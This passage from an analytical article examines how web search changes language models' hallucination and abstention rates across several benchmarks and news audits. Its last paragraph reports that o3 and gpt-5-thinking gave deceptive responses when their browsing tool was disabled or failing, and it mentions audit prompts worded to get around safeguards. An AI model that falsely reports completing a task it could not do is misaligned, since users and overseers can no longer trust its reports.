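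Training a model to abstain should therefore work best on questions about new songs, fictitious players and other names it has never seen. On questions about lesser-known details of famous people's lives, the training will probably make the model withhold more correct answers, because the signs that a particular fact is missing are much weaker than the signs that a name is new.

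## What internet access corrects and what it leaves

A model that can't detect when it lacks a fact may still answer correctly if it looks the fact up. Comparing the same model with and without search is therefore a useful way to test what causes wrong answers. If the only causes were outdated or missing facts, good search should remove nearly all the errors.

Search removes most errors on short factual questions. Many more errors remain when a model has to write a long answer and cite its sources. Search can also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know.

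### Short questions

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that without web access, gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, got 55 per cent of SimpleQA's questions right and 40 per cent wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives its accuracy with web search as 95.1 per cent. Even if all its other answers were wrong, that is almost nine tenths fewer errors. The two tests may have been set up slightly differently, but this is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

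The correct answers to SimpleQA's questions don't change over time, so few of the errors that search removed could have been outdated answers. The model may also have already learned some of the facts that search corrected, because a web page could help it recall them, as the source passages did in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested when models choose to search and how much searching helps. The paper's current version reports tests from August 2026. The first test set has 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training cutoffs. Each model answered once without search and once with the option to search up to twice.

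| Model | Correct without search (%) | Correct with search available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 |

Search cut the number of questions each model missed by half to two thirds, but it also made some right answers wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 questions. Its answer changed from wrong to right on 295 of them, changed from right to wrong on 33, and stayed wrong on 143.

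The paper gives the same breakdown for the other three models, but those figures conflict with the accuracy scores. For GPT-5, it lists 418 wrong answers without search, while an accuracy of 75.5 per cent implies only about 192. Kale also concludes that search made the models overconfident, but overconfidence alone cannot explain the 17-point calibration error the paper reports for GPT-5 with search. GPT-5 was right 90.7 per cent of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 9.3 points.

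### Longer answers from GPT-5

OpenAI tested longer answers with browsing on and off. It used LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that were wrong. The figures come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

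| Test | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off (%) | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on (%) | o3, browsing off (%) | o3, browsing on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it cut the error rates of both GPT-5 and o3 by about three quarters. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles, which a model can easily look up. On concepts, browsing removed only about a third of GPT-5's errors and a quarter of o3's.

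GPT-5 without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three tests, so switching from o3 to GPT-5 reduced errors more than giving o3 internet access did. Most of o3's errors on concepts remained when it had access, so lack of access can't be the main reason for them.

The comparison is imperfect because a model that browses may write about different things than one that doesn't, and the rate counts only the claims the model makes. The grader also checked claims on the web, so it could have accepted a false claim that the model had copied from a popular page.

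Other comparisons change more than search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models with and without their companies' search tools. The prompt with search included an instruction to use it only for current information or obscure facts outside the models' knowledge. Three of the models also had a second call when they used the search setup, which put their first answer into the required format. Any of these changes could affect the results.

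Errors are more common in ordinary use than on OpenAI's tests. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, 4.5 per cent of gpt-5-thinking's claims contained an error and 4.8 per cent of its responses contained a major error, according to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. For o3, the figures were 12.7 and 22 per cent. The automated grader behind these figures agreed with human judgements of whether a claim was true only 75 per cent of the time.

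*WildSEEK* (2026), a more recent test of how well models help people find information, found almost no benefit from search, which raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by 0.006 and lowered Claude 4.6's by 0.026. The test includes analytical questions as well as simple factual ones, and search may help less when a good answer depends on explaining and comparing facts than when it depends on finding a single name or date.

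### When a search fails

Before a model can give a current answer, it has to identify that the question needs a search. Kale's second set has 288 questions about facts that changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who now runs a company. The questions contain words like "current", but the models get no instruction to search.

The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of these questions. They answered wrongly every time they didn't search, as expected, since the answers had changed. GPT-5 didn't search on 23 questions, which made up more than a quarter of its roughly 82 errors. Some of its answers to those questions were probably the names of previous office-holders, as they would be offline.

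Even with search available, accuracy was only 61 to 71 per cent. Two people examined samples of up to 75 wrong answers per model to find out what had gone wrong after a search. The paper's percentages for GPT-5 add up to more than 100, but those for the other three models are consistent:

- **Poor queries** caused 39 to 45 per cent of the failures. The model left out an important detail, for example, or searched for something irrelevant.
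- **Poor sources** caused 40 to 48 per cent. The query was good, but the pages were outdated, unreliable or incomplete.
- **Misused evidence** caused 11 to 16 per cent. The model found the right information but gave a different answer.

Most of the failures therefore happened before the model received the right information. Kale also tried a separate program that always searched Google, summarised the titles and extracts of the top two results, and gave the summary to the model. Accuracy rose to between 85 and 91 per cent. The two systems differ in several ways, but this suggests that many of the outdated answers came from poor searching rather than an inability to use new facts.

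On the older facts, the models were most accurate when they didn't search and least accurate when they searched twice. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can reduce accuracy. A simpler explanation is that models search more when a question is hard, so the two groups of questions aren't comparable.

Difficult searches remain a problem for newer models. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests long web searches, GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest answer precision, at 68.3 per cent, and GPT-6-Luna-Pro had 67.4 per cent.

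### Real sources and unsupported claims

A model can find a suitable source and still misreport its contents. One model in the *HalluHard* study correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which the test was designed to exclude.

*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The research and medical questions come from papers published up to 2023 and guidelines available before 2023, so answering them doesn't require recent news. Another model generates two follow-up questions per conversation based on the responses, so each conversation has three responses. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

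For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each response. An automated judge looked for the cited source and read its text, including PDFs. It marked a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. For programming, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if the code used a nonexistent package, import or function. The table shows the share of claims (for programming, responses) marked as hallucinations.

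| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search (%) | GPT-5.2-thinking, search (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, no search (%) | Claude Opus 4.5, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search was much better at correcting references than at correcting what the models wrote about them. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with wrong references from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6 to 7 per cent for Opus 4.5. But with search on, 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5 per cent of Opus 4.5's still lacked support in the cited source. Nearly all the claims that failed did so at least partly for this reason.

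*HalluHard* counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited page doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so these rates don't mean that a third of what the models wrote was false. The models also had trouble checking research papers because they couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, while the judge could read them. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus more encyclopedic pages, so the difference between their rates may partly reflect how easy their sources were to read.

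The judge is fairly reliable. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers 97 per cent of the time about references and 87.9 per cent of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Its errors could change the exact rates, but they probably don't explain why unsupported claims were so much more common than wrong references.

A model can also repeat early mistakes as a conversation continues. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first response appeared again later, possibly because the model treats references already in the conversation as correct.

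Unsupported claims also occur in everyday search products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study of the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results, which found that about one in nine claims had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

### Search can discourage abstention

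Giving a model documents can make it less willing to abstain, even if they don't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared how often older models abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text (%) | Abstained with retrieved text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |

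Fewer abstentions are good if the text contains the answer, so Joren and colleagues used a model to sort the cases by whether the text was sufficient for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The models gave some wrong answers even when the text was sufficient, sometimes because they failed to combine several facts. When the text was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but they also answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, by using their own knowledge or guessing. A system that refused to answer whenever its sources were insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers.

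Gemini's figures probably exaggerate the effect of retrieved text. Its training must have covered at least some of the answers, so its refusal to answer anything without documents suggests that the set-up discouraged it from using what it had learned. GPT-4o's results changed little, so retrieved text doesn't always have much effect.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this by asking nine models 1,188 questions, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Half of the questions were unanswerable, including who won the 2030 World Cup, how many eggs tigers lay, and what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state.

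With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained fell from about 54 to 48 per cent. More than half of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The average for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2's rate rose slightly.

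Models declined to answer more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. A search for an unanswerable question usually returns pages on the same subject without such evidence, and a model can easily mistake a detail in those pages for the answer.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar change in commercial chatbots. According to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, they went from declining to answer 31 per cent of the time to never declining. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which lets chatbots answer news questions but exposes them to unreliable pages.

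The same figures also show an improvement that the headline omits. If 18 per cent of responses were false and the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the time, the other 51 per cent of responses refuted the false claim. A year later, that share had risen to 65 per cent. A mixture of right and wrong answers had replaced the refusals. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer.

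The audit is also much weaker evidence about search than a test of the same model with and without it. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard used ten false claims and worded each in three ways, one of which tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. That is only 30 questions per chatbot, all about claims chosen because they were false. The companies also changed their models during the year. Adding search can't explain the decline of Perplexity's chatbot, which already searched the web in 2024. The Decoder reports that it went from refuting every false claim to repeating almost half of them.

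The results also vary a lot from month to month. The rate of false claims was 28.5 per cent in the June 2025 report from NewsGuard (2025), 20 per cent in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35 per cent in August. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025 would have shown hardly any increase.

A newer test by NPR and NewsGuard produced better results. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. The results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 audit because the questions were neutral or assumed that the claim was true, and none were designed to defeat safeguards.

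Some of the failures show how search can supply a false answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

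### Which causes search addresses

Search can correct errors caused by outdated knowledge, missing knowledge or failed recall, as long as a reliable page exists and the model finds and uses it. Falsehoods learned in training are harder to correct because a search may return them again. For example, a search for the inventor of the light bulb may return the same popular story about Edison that was in the training data.

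Search can also prevent some fabrication by giving the model a fact to use. In a separate set of short questions without search, Fan and colleagues found that models made up answers more often about little-known artworks and research papers than about ones that didn't exist. The little-known works have real sources, so a search could often find the answer. Search can't supply an answer about a nonexistent work, so the model still has to detect that it has none.

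A model also needs to report when a search fails. OpenAI tested this by disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. o3 gave a deceptive response in 61 per cent of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11 per cent. During training, OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for reporting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks, including ones with broken tools.
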